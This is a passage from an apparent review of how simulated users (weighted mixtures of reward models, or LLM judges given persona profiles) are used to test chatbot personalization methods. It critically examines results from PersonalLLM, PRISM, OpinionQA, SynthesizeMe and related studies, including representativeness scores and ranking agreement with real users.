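Stating a direction for every taste is therefore the better protection, but it has drawbacks. It excludes users who don't care, and many real people may not. It can also weaken the taste that the researcher wants to study. When the profile included a preference for muted colours, some models made fewer risky choices in the sales task. For Qwen3-32B, adding a stated preference reduced the intended effect of the risk description to 82% of its original size.

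Irrelevant details can change how much a described attitude affects a simulated user's choices, and asking the model about the user's tastes doesn't reveal this. Ren and colleagues attached irrelevant brochure colours to the two funds in a set of 60 investment decisions. The colours changed the estimated effect of the attitude to risk by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. Blocking the models' access to the risk description while they evaluated the colour options removed 72% to 88% of this side effect, but the same blocking weakened the intended effect in the sales task.

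These experiments used products and investments, and the models in the controlled tests were fairly small. Side effects may be weaker for a stronger judge choosing between chatbot responses. They also varied widely between models. When the colours were red and blue at equal saturation, two models showed almost no side effects and two others failed on more than four fifths of the items. Researchers who build persona users should therefore run the test on their own judge, with pairs of responses that differ only in qualities the new sentence should not affect.

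Changing the weights in a mixture user also has side effects. Raising the weight on one base model reduces the others' share and increases the influence of everything that model rewards, not only the quality the researcher had in mind. But the researcher can calculate these effects before running an experiment, because they follow from known scores.

### One study with both kinds of user

*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) simulated users with numbers and with profiles for the same purpose. Its router is software that learns each user's preferences from earlier choices and decides which of ten language models should answer that user's question.

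The numerical users balance performance against cost:

score = a · performance − b · cost

Performance is the accuracy of the answer or its overlap with a reference answer, and cost is the price of the tokens. The nine users in the main experiment range from a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for someone very careful with money, to a = 1 and b = 0, for someone who ignores the price. The formula combines measured quantities instead of reward models' scores, so these are not quite mixture users, but they offer the same kind of control. Suppose one model has a performance of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6, and another has a performance of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. The first model scores higher when 0.2a is greater than 0.5b, which is true for the three users with a of 0.8 or more. The other six prefer the cheaper model. The larger version of the experiment has 1,000 users, but they too differ only in how they weigh performance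 against cost, so they add finer steps but no new kinds of preference.

For the other population, a language model judge read a profile and picked the best of the ten answers. One profile describes a literature enthusiast who likes eloquent, emotional answers, and another describes a busy executive who wants concise ones. Performance and cost don't capture these tastes, but the judge's instructions partly overrode them. Both versions of the prompt tell the judge to ignore the length of the answers, so it has to prefer concise answers for the executive without considering length. The second version also tells it to choose the answer that is best in "correctness, clarity, and relevance", which vary little from user to user.

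The larger experiment combined 200 profiles with three judges and two versions of the prompt, and counted the result as 1,200 users. These combinations may not all be separate users. If the six versions of a profile choose the same answers, they are one user counted six times. If they choose different answers, the variety comes from the judges and prompts, and the profile has not determined what the user wants. The six sets of choices would be more useful for measuring how precisely a profile controls a user's preferences, since they show how much those preferences change with the judge or prompt.

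The two populations also differ in how well a tester knows the correct answer. For the nine numerical users, the best possible average score was 0.304, and the router reached 0.255, or 84% of it. For the nine persona users, the router predicted the judge's favourite 44.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The paper treats 100% as the best possible result, but no router could reach that if the judge would pick a different favourite when asked again, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the router.

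The choice of simulation also affected the ranking of methods. Dai and colleagues' own router came first with both simulated populations and with 40 real people. A rival called RouterDC came second with the nine persona users but fourth out of five with the numerical ones. The researchers had to change the set of ten candidate models between the two experiments because providers kept withdrawing older models, which may explain part of this difference.

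### Getting the same user twice

A mixture user's choices among PersonalLLM's existing responses are perfectly repeatable, because the reward models' scores are saved in a file and anyone who applies the user's weights to them gets the same favourite. Zollo and colleagues also checked that the reward models gave the same scores when run again.

A researcher can store a persona user's choices for reuse. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a study that saved every response from a judge with the prompt that produced it, so that others can repeat the analysis without paying for new calls. But saved choices only cover questions the judge has already answered. A new response needs a new judgment, and the judge may have changed by then.

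This is a particular risk with models that a company runs on its own computers. As *Chasing Shadows* (2025) points out, one model name can refer to several versions over time, so researchers need to record the exact version or at least the date. Even that may not help once the company has withdrawn the version. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found a large change between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On claims about Black Americans, the model's average rating changed by 1.54 points when the prompt gave no gender and by 2.05 points when it was answering as a man. The next version, from two months later, showed no significant change. These models are old, but the example shows that an update can change a persona's answers by a different amount than it changes the answers the model gives without one.

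Providers can also update a model without warning. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on a materials science task for 18 months and reported that the error jumped within a day after one undocumented change. The safest judge is an open model that the researcher has downloaded, because it stays the same as long as someone keeps the file.

A persona user's behavior still depends on the prompt's wording when the model is fixed. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three prompts that gave the same demographic facts in different words and layouts, and scored how well the simulated participants matched known results. The table compares how much that score changed across the three prompts with how much it changed across four simulation designs.

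| Model and study | Range across three wordings | Range across four designs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, study 2 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral Nemo, study 8 | 6.0 points | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, study 2 | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, study 8 | 13.3 points | 24.4 points |

In three of the four cases, rewording the prompt mattered at least roughly half as much as changing the design. A researcher comparing two kinds of profile should therefore try several wordings of each.

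Individual answers can change more than the average does. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five open models with 41 personas under 48 combinations of prompt format and temperature. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy differed by only 1.6 percentage points between two typical settings. Yet only 47% of the questions it answered correctly as a given persona in at least one setting were answered correctly in all 48. The format of the question caused more instability than the temperature. These were multiple-choice questions with right answers, and success in all 48 settings is a strict requirement. But a personalization method learns from individual users' choices, which can be unstable even when the population's averages are stable.

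Models can also be too insensitive. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the meaning of moral dilemmas by rewording them slightly. People changed their ratings accordingly, while language models gave nearly the same ratings as before. A good check on a persona user therefore needs two kinds of edit to the profile. Rewording it or reordering its attributes should not change the user's choices, but reversing a stated preference should.

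### What each choice costs

Mixture users cost almost nothing once the base models have scored the responses. PersonalLLM's background population of 10,000 users, each with choices on 50 prompts, needs no further language model calls. Simulating the same population with personas would take 500,000 calls to a judge, one for each choice among eight responses. If each response has up to 512 tokens, the judge would read up to about 2 billion tokens. At the prices Dai and colleagues list, that comes to roughly $400 for a judge with 8 billion parameters and $1,800 for one with 70 billion. This is affordable for one population, but a researcher has to pay again after every change to the profiles, the prompt or the judge.

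New responses change the comparison, because all ten base models have to score each one.

| Task | Mixture users | Persona users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users choose among stored responses to 50 prompts each | No new runs | 500,000 calls |
| 1,000 users all score the same new response | 10 runs | 1,000 calls |
| 1,000 users each score a different new response | 10,000 runs | 1,000 calls |

The last row shows the usual situation when testing a personalization method, since the method writes a separate response for each user. Mixture users then need ten times as many runs. Each run takes little compute, because the base models have at most about 8 billion parameters and return a single number, but the researcher has to keep ten models working. Persona users need only one judge, and they may take fewer resources for this step if a small model can play the persona well enough.

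## How close is each kind of user to real people?

A simulated population can resemble a real one in two ways. It can match the overall distribution of choices, so that about the same share of simulated and real users prefer each response. Or each simulated user can make the same choices as a particular real person. A simulation can do well at one of these and fail at the other.

### Matching a population and predicting a person

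Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer B. A simulation that chooses at random for each person, with a 60% chance of A, will come close to the real split, but it will be right about a given person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If every simulated user chooses A instead, the simulation is right about 60% of the people, but its split is 100 to 0. A researcher who wants the most accurate guess about each person, and has little information about them, will therefore tend to produce simulated users who agree with each other too much.

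Accuracy about individuals limits the error in the distribution. If a simulation predicts 90% of people's choices correctly, its predicted split between responses can be at most 10 percentage points off, and only if every error favours the same response. But a simulation can get the split right and still be wrong about many individuals. Similarly, GPT-4o came close to the returning PRISM participants' overall ranking of four models but did much worse on each person's preferences.

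### Mixture users on opinion surveys

A mixture user has no biography, so there is no particular person whose choices it should match. Zollo and colleagues therefore tested mixture users as a population, using survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the American respondents' answers and demographic details. One question is about how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions. The simulated users chose among the answer options instead of a chatbot's responses, and the researchers compared their choices with the real answers.

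For a question with N ordered options, the score is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which Moon and colleagues used to measure how far simulated answers were from real ones. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone has to move from one end to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The average over all questions is called the representativeness score.

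Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a simulation that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but many other measures would treat both as equally wrong. The researchers left out refusals and, when a hedging option such as "about the same" was listed last, moved it to the middle of the scale.

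The mixture users scored 0.839 against the American population as a whole, higher than any of the nine language models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. They also scored highest for 59 of 60 demographic groups. The exception was people who had not finished high school, for whom ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.835 and the mixture users scored 0.832.

These scores are further from perfect than they look. On a question with four options, a score of 0.839 corresponds to a distance of about 0.48, as if nearly half of the simulated users were one option away from where they should be. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, all 60 groups were closer to the general population than any language model was. Zollo and colleagues say their simulated users are nearly as representative as some large groups.

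The 59 wins are also less impressive than they seem, because mixture users don't belong to demographic groups. Each score compares one real group, such as Buddhists or Republicans, with the entire simulated population. All 60 comparisons use the same simulated answers, so they are far from independent. The scores range only from 0.803 to 0.841. The lowest is for Orthodox Christians, who also had the lowest score with three of the four language models that Zollo and colleagues list for comparison. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from how each group answered the survey rather than from the mixture users.

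### What random answers would score

A simulation can get a high representativeness score without any information about people's opinions. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of people choose the four options of a question, and simulated users choose at random, so each option gets 25%. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a paper on simulating opinions with language models, uses running totals to calculate the distance between two such distributions.

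| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Random answers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.40. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.87, which is higher than the mixture users' average. If every simulated user instead picks the third option, the most popular one, the score is only 0.77. On this question, a simulation with no information scores higher than one that correctly identifies the most popular answer.

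Random answers score poorly when people nearly agree. For example, if 90% choose the first option and 10% the second, random answers score 0.53. Whether 0.839 is good therefore depends on what random answers would score over all the questions. Zollo and colleagues don't report that figure, and it isn't among Santurkar and colleagues' main results, but anyone with the survey data could calculate it.

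The scores of the older language models suggest that random answers would do fairly well. Of the nine models, ada scored highest for every political and income group, from 0.79 to 0.83. When Santurkar and colleagues added a description of a group to the prompt, most of the other models moved somewhat closer to that group's answers, but ada did not. The newer and more capable text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and it scored between 0.66 and 0.72 for the same groups. We would expect this pattern if the score depends more on how spread out a model's answers are than on how accurate they are.

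All nine models date from 2022 or earlier, so beating them is weak evidence of how mixture users compare with current language models. The mixture users may also have scored better because their answers were spread out. Reward models learn to score a chatbot's responses, and their scores for a bare "not at all" could be close to arbitrary. Ten reward models with arbitrary favourites would still divide the users among the options, which might earn a respectable score. Shuffling each reward model's scores among a question's options would test this. If the reward models' opinions matter, the representativeness score should drop sharply.

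Persona users have no comparable score. In the experiment with group descriptions, Santurkar and colleagues tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group to the model in three ways, such as telling it to pretend to be a Democrat. Most models improved a little but still matched some groups better than others. For each question, the researchers kept the description that best matched the real answers, so even this small improvement is probably overstated. Anthology's life stories were tested in a similar way, but with different models and a different selection of questions.

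### Agreement about what a profile means

People can read a persona user's profile as easily as a judge can, so their answers for a persona can be compared with a language model's. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant answered ten questions while imitating their persona. The researchers took the majority answer of three participants, with the fourth as a spare, and compared it with a language model's answer for the same persona. GPT-4's agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

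Kappa can take only a few values with so few questions. If a persona's answers split evenly between two options, one disagreement in ten gives a kappa of 0.8 and two give 0.6. GPT-4's typical result may therefore mean one or two disagreements per persona. That is good agreement, though Castricato and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with the participants even more.

None of the participants was the person in the profile. When a crowdworker imitates a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines, the answers show what the crowdworker thinks such a woman would like. GPT-4's answers may well reflect the same assumptions, and both could be wrong about her. The test can catch a judge that ignores or misreads profiles, but it measures whether people and language models interpret a profile the same way. A high kappa is no evidence that either can predict a real person's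 taste.

The same limit applies to the much larger dataset in *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Nine evaluators read a persona and chose the response that suited it best and was most helpful. Tao and colleagues then removed the pairs from the harder levels on which the evaluators agreed least, which left 8,298 pairs of responses. The best language models picked the evaluators' choice about 80% of the time, with roughly 90% on the easy pairs and 70% on the hard ones.

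RM-Mistral-7B, one of the reward models they tested, has the same name as one of PersonalLLM's ten base models. Its 77.4% accuracy may mean that an ordinary reward model can use a profile. It may also mean that the model recognized the better response without using the profile, since the evaluators also had to favour the more helpful response and many of the easy pairs set a tailored response against a generic one. Its accuracy with the wrong persona would help to settle this.

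### Predicting what real people chose

A stricter test gives the judge a real person's details and compares its choice with the one that person made. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports an early version of this test with four language models. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which had the highest average. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | GPT-4's accuracy |
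|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The response that reflects the person's attributes | 94.6% |
| PRISM | The chatbot response the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The person's reaction to an upsetting news article | 59.1% |

The first dataset is easy because one of the two responses obviously matches the profile. In the paper's example, the person enjoys outdoor activities and the responses are "I love hiking" and "I prefer watching movies indoors". This tests reading comprehension, much like PERSONA's human test. Accuracy fell steeply when the judge had to predict something the profile didn't contain.

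Very little of the persona users' 72.8% accuracy on PRISM came from the profiles. When the researchers kept only the person's religion in the profile, GPT-4 was right in 723 of 995 cases, or 72.7%, the same percentage as with the full profile in that comparison. The researchers explain that in many PRISM pairs, one response is so much better that nearly everyone would prefer it. A judge can therefore predict many individual choices without knowing anything about the people making them.

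Survey questions don't have this problem, since no answer is better written than another. On OpinionQA, accuracy was 58.8% with religion alone and 63.4% with the full profile, so the rest of the profile added only 4.6 percentage points.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. Predictions it rated 80 or higher were right 90.8% of the time on PRISM and 80.4% on OpinionQA. The researchers recommend keeping only these predictions when no real judgments are available, but GPT-4 was this certain in only 12% of PRISM cases and 16% of OpinionQA cases. In most of those PRISM cases, it was still this certain when given only the person's religion, and it was right 88% of the time. On PRISM, then, it seems to be certain about pairs in which one response is obviously better. Keeping only such pairs would remove many of the questions of taste for which researchers want a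 simulated user.

A more capable judge might not do much better, because people who read the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4. For 300 of the OpinionQA cases, Dong and colleagues had three crowdworkers predict the person's answer and took the majority. They were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference of three cases. Two crowdworkers who read the same profile agreed only about 60% of the time. This is probably because age, education, religion and similar facts don't determine most opinions. As the researchers point out, knowing that someone is a doctor tells you little about their favourite drink.

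### Profiles inferred from earlier choices

If demographic facts reveal so little about taste, a profile based on a person's earlier choices should work better. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write one automatically. A language model looks at a pair of responses, guesses which one the user chose, and explains its guess. The method discards the explanations behind wrong guesses. It repeats this with ten random selections of the user's choices and keeps the selection that best predicts other choices held back for checking. The language model then writes a persona based on the remaining explanations. Finally, the method selects some of the user's actual choices to serve as examples alongside the persona.

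The check is weak for users who have made few choices. There are only two responses to choose from, so a wrong explanation can still come with a right guess. If three choices are held back and none of the ten selections contains useful information, each selection has a one in eight chance of predicting all three correctly. If the ten results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one selection gets all three right.

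Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real choices by 854 people, 723 from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The median number of pairs per person was 22 for PRISM and 7 for Chatbot Arena. The researchers removed prompts that left little room for personalization, and kept only pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed. They then measured accuracy on 378 of the PRISM users and 89 of the Chatbot Arena users. The table shows the results for their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

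| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no profile | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | not available | 53.9% |
| Judge with inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples of earlier choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Judge with inferred persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on many users' choices, with no profile | 71.5% | 63.5% |

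Neither demographics nor an inferred persona beat having no profile by more than the judges' margin of error, which is about 4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 on PRISM. Examples of the user's earlier choices helped on PRISM and probably on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues report that their method beat demographics by 3.87 points on PRISM, but that figure comes from the version that uses only examples and no persona.

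Smaller models gave mixed results. With Llama 3.1 8B, an inferred persona raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 53.7% on PRISM. With Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 50.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 51.7% to 51.1% on PRISM. All four changes are within the margin of error. The full method reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM with the 8B model, using persona-writing instructions optimized on the 70B model. With the full method, seven models from other developers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, did only slightly better on PRISM, scoring between 56% and 59%.

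These accuracies are much lower than GPT-4's 72.8%, mainly because the researchers selected pairs on which five judges disagreed. When the judges split three to two, either 60% or 40% of them are right, so similar judges can't do much better than 60% on a dataset of such pairs. This selection removed the easy cases that had raised accuracy in earlier results on PRISM. It may also have favoured the trained reward model, which wasn't one of the five judges. The reward model's training data gave it another advantage, because it included tens of thousands of choices from the same two sources.

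Still, the reward model predicted individual choices better than any judge with a profile, even though it gives a response the same score for every user. Adding the inferred personas to its input changed its accuracy by little more than one percentage point in either direction, for all three model sizes. On these datasets, knowing what users generally like was more useful for predicting a user's choices than any of the tested descriptions of that user.

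A separate check shows that the personas captured little about individuals. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the persona inferred for each participant strongly matched their statement. With the 70B model, 56.1% of the personas matched, but 46% to 47% matched the statement of a randomly chosen participant. Many of the personas are probably too general to tell people apart. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the two largest groups were about analytical depth and structured information, which many people would say they like.

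### Simulated audiences for visual designs

The studies described so far give each judge a fairly short profile. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* tested whether more detail would help, using 29 studies that organizations had run on UXtweak, a platform for testing websites and apps with real people. In those studies, 2,073 participants completed 78 tasks, each a choice between visual designs such as page layouts, illustrations or notifications. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the same images and had it choose on the participants' behalf.

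In most of the experiments, GPT-4.1 read a description of the whole audience and produced answers for 20 participants at once, which the researchers call a mega-persona.

| Simulation | Tasks where the simulated answers differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|
| Audience, detailed description | 44% |
| Audience, no description | 46% |
| Audience, detailed description, GPT-5.2 | 38% |
| Individuals, each with a detailed persona | 91% |

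Taking away the details made almost no difference, but with 78 tasks, the comparison could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. When a study wasn't aimed at a specific demographic or personality profile, the researchers filled in the description with statistics on internet users and the general population, such as their typical ages and education, rather than details about the actual participants. They removed the details only from the audience description, so the experiment doesn't show whether detail helps when a model plays one person.

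The last row most resembles the persona users in the rest of this comparison, and its results are by far the worst. The simulated individuals agreed with each other too much. On a scale where 0 means that everyone chose the same design and 1 means an even split, the real participants averaged 0.86, the simulated individuals 0.28, and the simulated audience 0.93. GPT-4.1 evidently varied its answers when it simulated a whole group, but made nearly the same choice each time when it simulated people separately. As in the 60–40 example, making the best guess about each person produces a population without a minority.

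The audience simulation was not very accurate either. Its most popular design was also the participants' favourite in 53% of tasks. The simulated users chose an average of 2.6 different designs per task, so there were usually at least two or three options, and guessing would have found the favourite perhaps 35% to 50% of the time. The average study had only about 70 participants, so a lack of significant difference is also weak evidence that the simulation matched the participants.

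GPT-4.1's explanations for its choices suggest one reason for the poor fit. It sometimes praised the visibility of buttons that were identical in all the designs, whereas people often pointed to a specific difference between the options. Judging images may be harder for a language model than judging text, so the results may not carry over to chatbot responses. The researchers also work for UXtweak, whose business depends on tests with real people. They used 29 genuine studies from different organizations, which makes the finding more credible, but they couldn't release the data for others to check.

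### Fitting a mixture to a real person

The equivalent test for mixture users would fit the ten weights to some of a real person's choices and measure how well those weights predict the person's other choices. PersonalLLM doesn't report such a test, so it provides no direct evidence that a mixture of its reward models can represent a real person.

The nearest result comes from Ryan and colleagues, whose comparison included a method called PAL. PAL gives each user a set of weights over a few typical preference patterns. Unlike PersonalLLM, it learns these patterns from the data instead of taking them from existing reward models.

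| Method and model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no profile, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| PAL, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 56.8% |
| Shared reward model, Llama 3.2 3B | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Judge with no profile, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| PAL, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Shared reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 64.3% |

PAL predicted people's choices somewhat better than a judge with no profile, but worse than a single reward model shared by everyone. The shared model's larger training set may again account for some of its lead over PAL. This result fits the finding by Eldagla and colleagues, described earlier, that a personal component didn't reliably improve predictions for real users.

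The lack of data makes this test difficult to run. A mixture of ten reward models has nine free weights, and the typical Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark supplied seven pairs. Each choice rules out only the weights that would have led to the other response. If all ten models agree on a pair, the choice rules out either no weights or all of them. Many very different mixtures would usually fit all seven choices perfectly. Community Alignment, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, would be a better dataset to start with.

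Researchers could get part of the answer without fitting any weights, by counting the choices in PRISM or Community Alignment where all ten reward models score the rejected response higher. No mixture of the models can reproduce those choices, so their proportion limits how well any mixture could describe real people. If it were 20%, for example, even perfectly fitted weights would get at least 20% of the choices wrong.

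### People contradict themselves

A mixture user that prefers A to B will choose A every time. People are less consistent, especially when they like two responses about equally. They may also change their minds or pay less attention when they compare the same pair again.

Inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict a person's choices. Suppose that a person picks A with probability p each time, and that one answer doesn't influence the next. The person gives the same answer twice with probability r = p² + (1 − p)². The best prediction is whichever response the person picks more often, and solving for p shows that it is right with probability

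(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If some choices are firmer than others, the same formula gives an upper limit on the average accuracy.

| Choices repeated the second time | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 72% |

The experiments with PRISM and Chatbot Arena compare each prediction with a single recorded choice, so we can't tell how close the predictions came to the limit set by how consistently people repeat their own choices. The shared reward model's 63.5% on PRISM would be a poor result if people repeated 95% of their choices, and a fairly good one if they repeated 60%. The lower rate is plausible for this dataset, because pairs that divide five judges may also be pairs on which one person might choose differently the second time. Asking even a few hundred participants to judge some of their pairs again would make the existing accuracies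 much easier to interpret.

Persona users can contradict themselves because their choices can change with the sampling temperature, the order of the responses or the layout of the prompt. This variation doesn't reflect how unsure the person in the profile would be.

The consistency of mixture users is easier to correct. A user can choose between two responses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always choosing the one with the higher score. If the scores differ by 1, the user has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response, and repeats its choice 61% of the time when asked again. If they differ by 3, these figures rise to 95% and 91%. The user is therefore more consistent when the gap between scores is larger, as people presumably are. Multiplying all of a user's scores by a constant makes the user more or less consistent, but choosing a realistic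 constant requires knowing how often real people repeat their choices.

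## Do methods developed on simulated users work for real ones?

A test on simulated users is useful only if the personalization method that performs best on it also performs best with real people. Researchers can check this by running the same methods on real and simulated users and comparing the rankings, or by training a system on simulated users and asking real people to judge what it writes. The first check takes fewer resources, but the second is closer to what a chatbot's users would experience.

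### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the first kind of check on eight approaches, some personalized and some not. They used the three datasets compared earlier. Personalized Soups has simulated users with opposite stated preferences, PersonalLLM uses eight single reward models as users, and TL;DR has five human annotators. The table shows how many held-out choices each approach predicted correctly with the largest training set.

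| Approach | How it handles the user | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized reward model | Learns a set of numbers for each user alongside shared preferences | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Individual reward models | Trains a separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | Compresses a user's choices into a short code | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | Learns from many users how to generalize from a few choices | 51% | 81% | 59% |
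| Conditional reward model | Puts the user's ID before the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Pooled reward model | Ignores the user | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Existing reward model | Ignores the user and has no training on the dataset | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three of the user's choices on similar prompts | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The personalized reward model came first on all three datasets, so a researcher with only simulated users would have chosen the method that also worked best for the human annotators. The other methods' rankings varied more across datasets. Individual reward models came second on both simulated datasets, but on the human annotators they did worse than both the pooled model and the existing reward model, which had not learned from any of the annotators' choices. GPO came third on PersonalLLM but was little better than guessing on Personalized Soups.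 VPL beat the pooled model by 13 points on Personalized Soups but only matched it on the other two datasets.

The eight approaches rank similarly on the two simulated datasets, Personalized Soups and PersonalLLM, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation with the ranking on TL;DR is only 0.6 for Personalized Soups and 0.4 for PersonalLLM. These figures are rough because seven of the eight approaches are within nine points of each other on TL;DR and the paper gives no margins of error.

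The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 examples from Personalized Soups, individual reward models reached 74% and the personalized reward model 55%. With 10,000, the personalized model reached 83% and the individual models 79%.

According to the abstract, methods can differ by as much as 36% when users strongly disagree. This matches the gap between 86% and 50% on Personalized Soups, but that dataset almost guarantees a large gap because its users' opposite preferences cancel out when pooled. Any method that fails to tell the users apart can only guess. On TL;DR, the best method beat the pooled model by only four points. The size of an improvement on simulated users is therefore a poor guide to its size on real ones.

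An average can also hide a method's poor accuracy for some users. One of PersonalLLM's eight users agreed with the majority on only a third of pairs. The personalized reward model predicted this user's choices correctly 57% of the time, compared with 71% for an individual reward model and 81% for GPO. But GPO did slightly worse than guessing for two of the other users. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for every user, so VPL had probably not learned to tell users apart.

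### Side effects on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether training on these preferences damages a reward model's general judgment. They started with a model that did well on RewardBench, trained it on each dataset, and tested it again.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Personalized Soups, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| Personalized Soups, individual | 82% | 77% |
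| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, individual | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, individual | 93% | 84% |

The paper calls this loss a "personalization tax" and puts it at up to 20%. However, the pooled reward models, which don't personalize, lost more than the individual ones on every dataset. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the preference data. The losses were largest on the two simulated datasets.

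This makes sense for Personalized Soups, because some of its users want unfriendly or uninformative answers. A model that learns to reward those qualities may well get worse at recognizing good answers in general. Developers who train on simulated preferences should therefore repeat their safety tests afterwards, even if the system doesn't adapt to individual users.

### A built-in advantage on mixture users

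PersonalLLM may favour some methods because of how it makes its users. Some personalization methods assume the same formula that defines a mixture user, a weighted sum of scoring functions that all users share. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns the shared functions from many users' choices and then fits a new user's weights. As in PersonalLLM, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With at least ten functions, LoRe can in principle represent every mixture user perfectly.

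Suppose one user weights two base models 0.9 and 0.1, another weights them 0.3 and 0.7, and a third weights them 0.6 and 0.4. The third user's weights are halfway between those of the other two, so the third user's score for any response to any prompt is the average of theirs. In the same way, a method given the exact scores of ten sufficiently different mixture users could calculate the scores of everyone else in the population.

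The task is even easier at PersonalLLM's usual setting, because most users largely follow one of the ten base models. A choice that splits the models five against five would rule out half of them, so four well-chosen questions could be enough to identify the model a user follows. Real choices seldom split the models evenly, but the number of questions needed is still small.

Persona users have no such formula. A judge playing the retired history teacher might prefer long answers about museums and short ones about food, and a fixed set of shared scores may not capture that. Persona users may still differ in only a few ways. A researcher could check by having many personas score the same responses and calculating how many shared functions it takes to reproduce the scores.

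*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRe on two other datasets. In its version of TL;DR, users differ in a simple two-way preference about style. LoRe correctly predicted 82.6% of new users' choices there, compared with 73.7% for a pooled reward model. The pooled model was more accurate than LoRe on PRISM, where 139 new users supplied an average of 14.5 preferences each.

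| Method | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 77.9% |
| PReF | 74.3% |
| PAL | 70.7% |
| VPL | 68.4% |
| LoRe | 66.0% |
| Pooled reward model, second design | 62.1% |
| Separate small network for each user | 52.8% |

No personalized method beat the better pooled model. LoRe's margin of error is 4.6 points and the pooled model's is 3.6, so the 12-point gap between them is probably not due to chance. Ryan and colleagues also found that their shared reward model predicted choices on PRISM better than any personalized method. But the two pooled models in the table differ by 16 points even though neither uses information about the user, so the design of the reward model mattered at least as much as personalization.

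These results fit the structural argument. LoRe did well where users differed in one simple way and badly where their differences were less tidy and each person supplied little data. The results don't prove the argument, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their size and the reward models used. Still, when a method based on weighted sums wins on PersonalLLM, part of its lead may come from assuming the same formula that was used to create the users, so it also needs testing on users made in some other way.

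### Predicting choices and writing responses

All the accuracies so far measure how well a reward model predicts a choice between two finished responses. Rezk and colleagues tested whether the reward models that predict these choices best also help a chatbot write responses.

They used reward-guided decoding, which personalizes a chatbot without retraining it for every user. At each step, the chatbot proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Each token gets a score:

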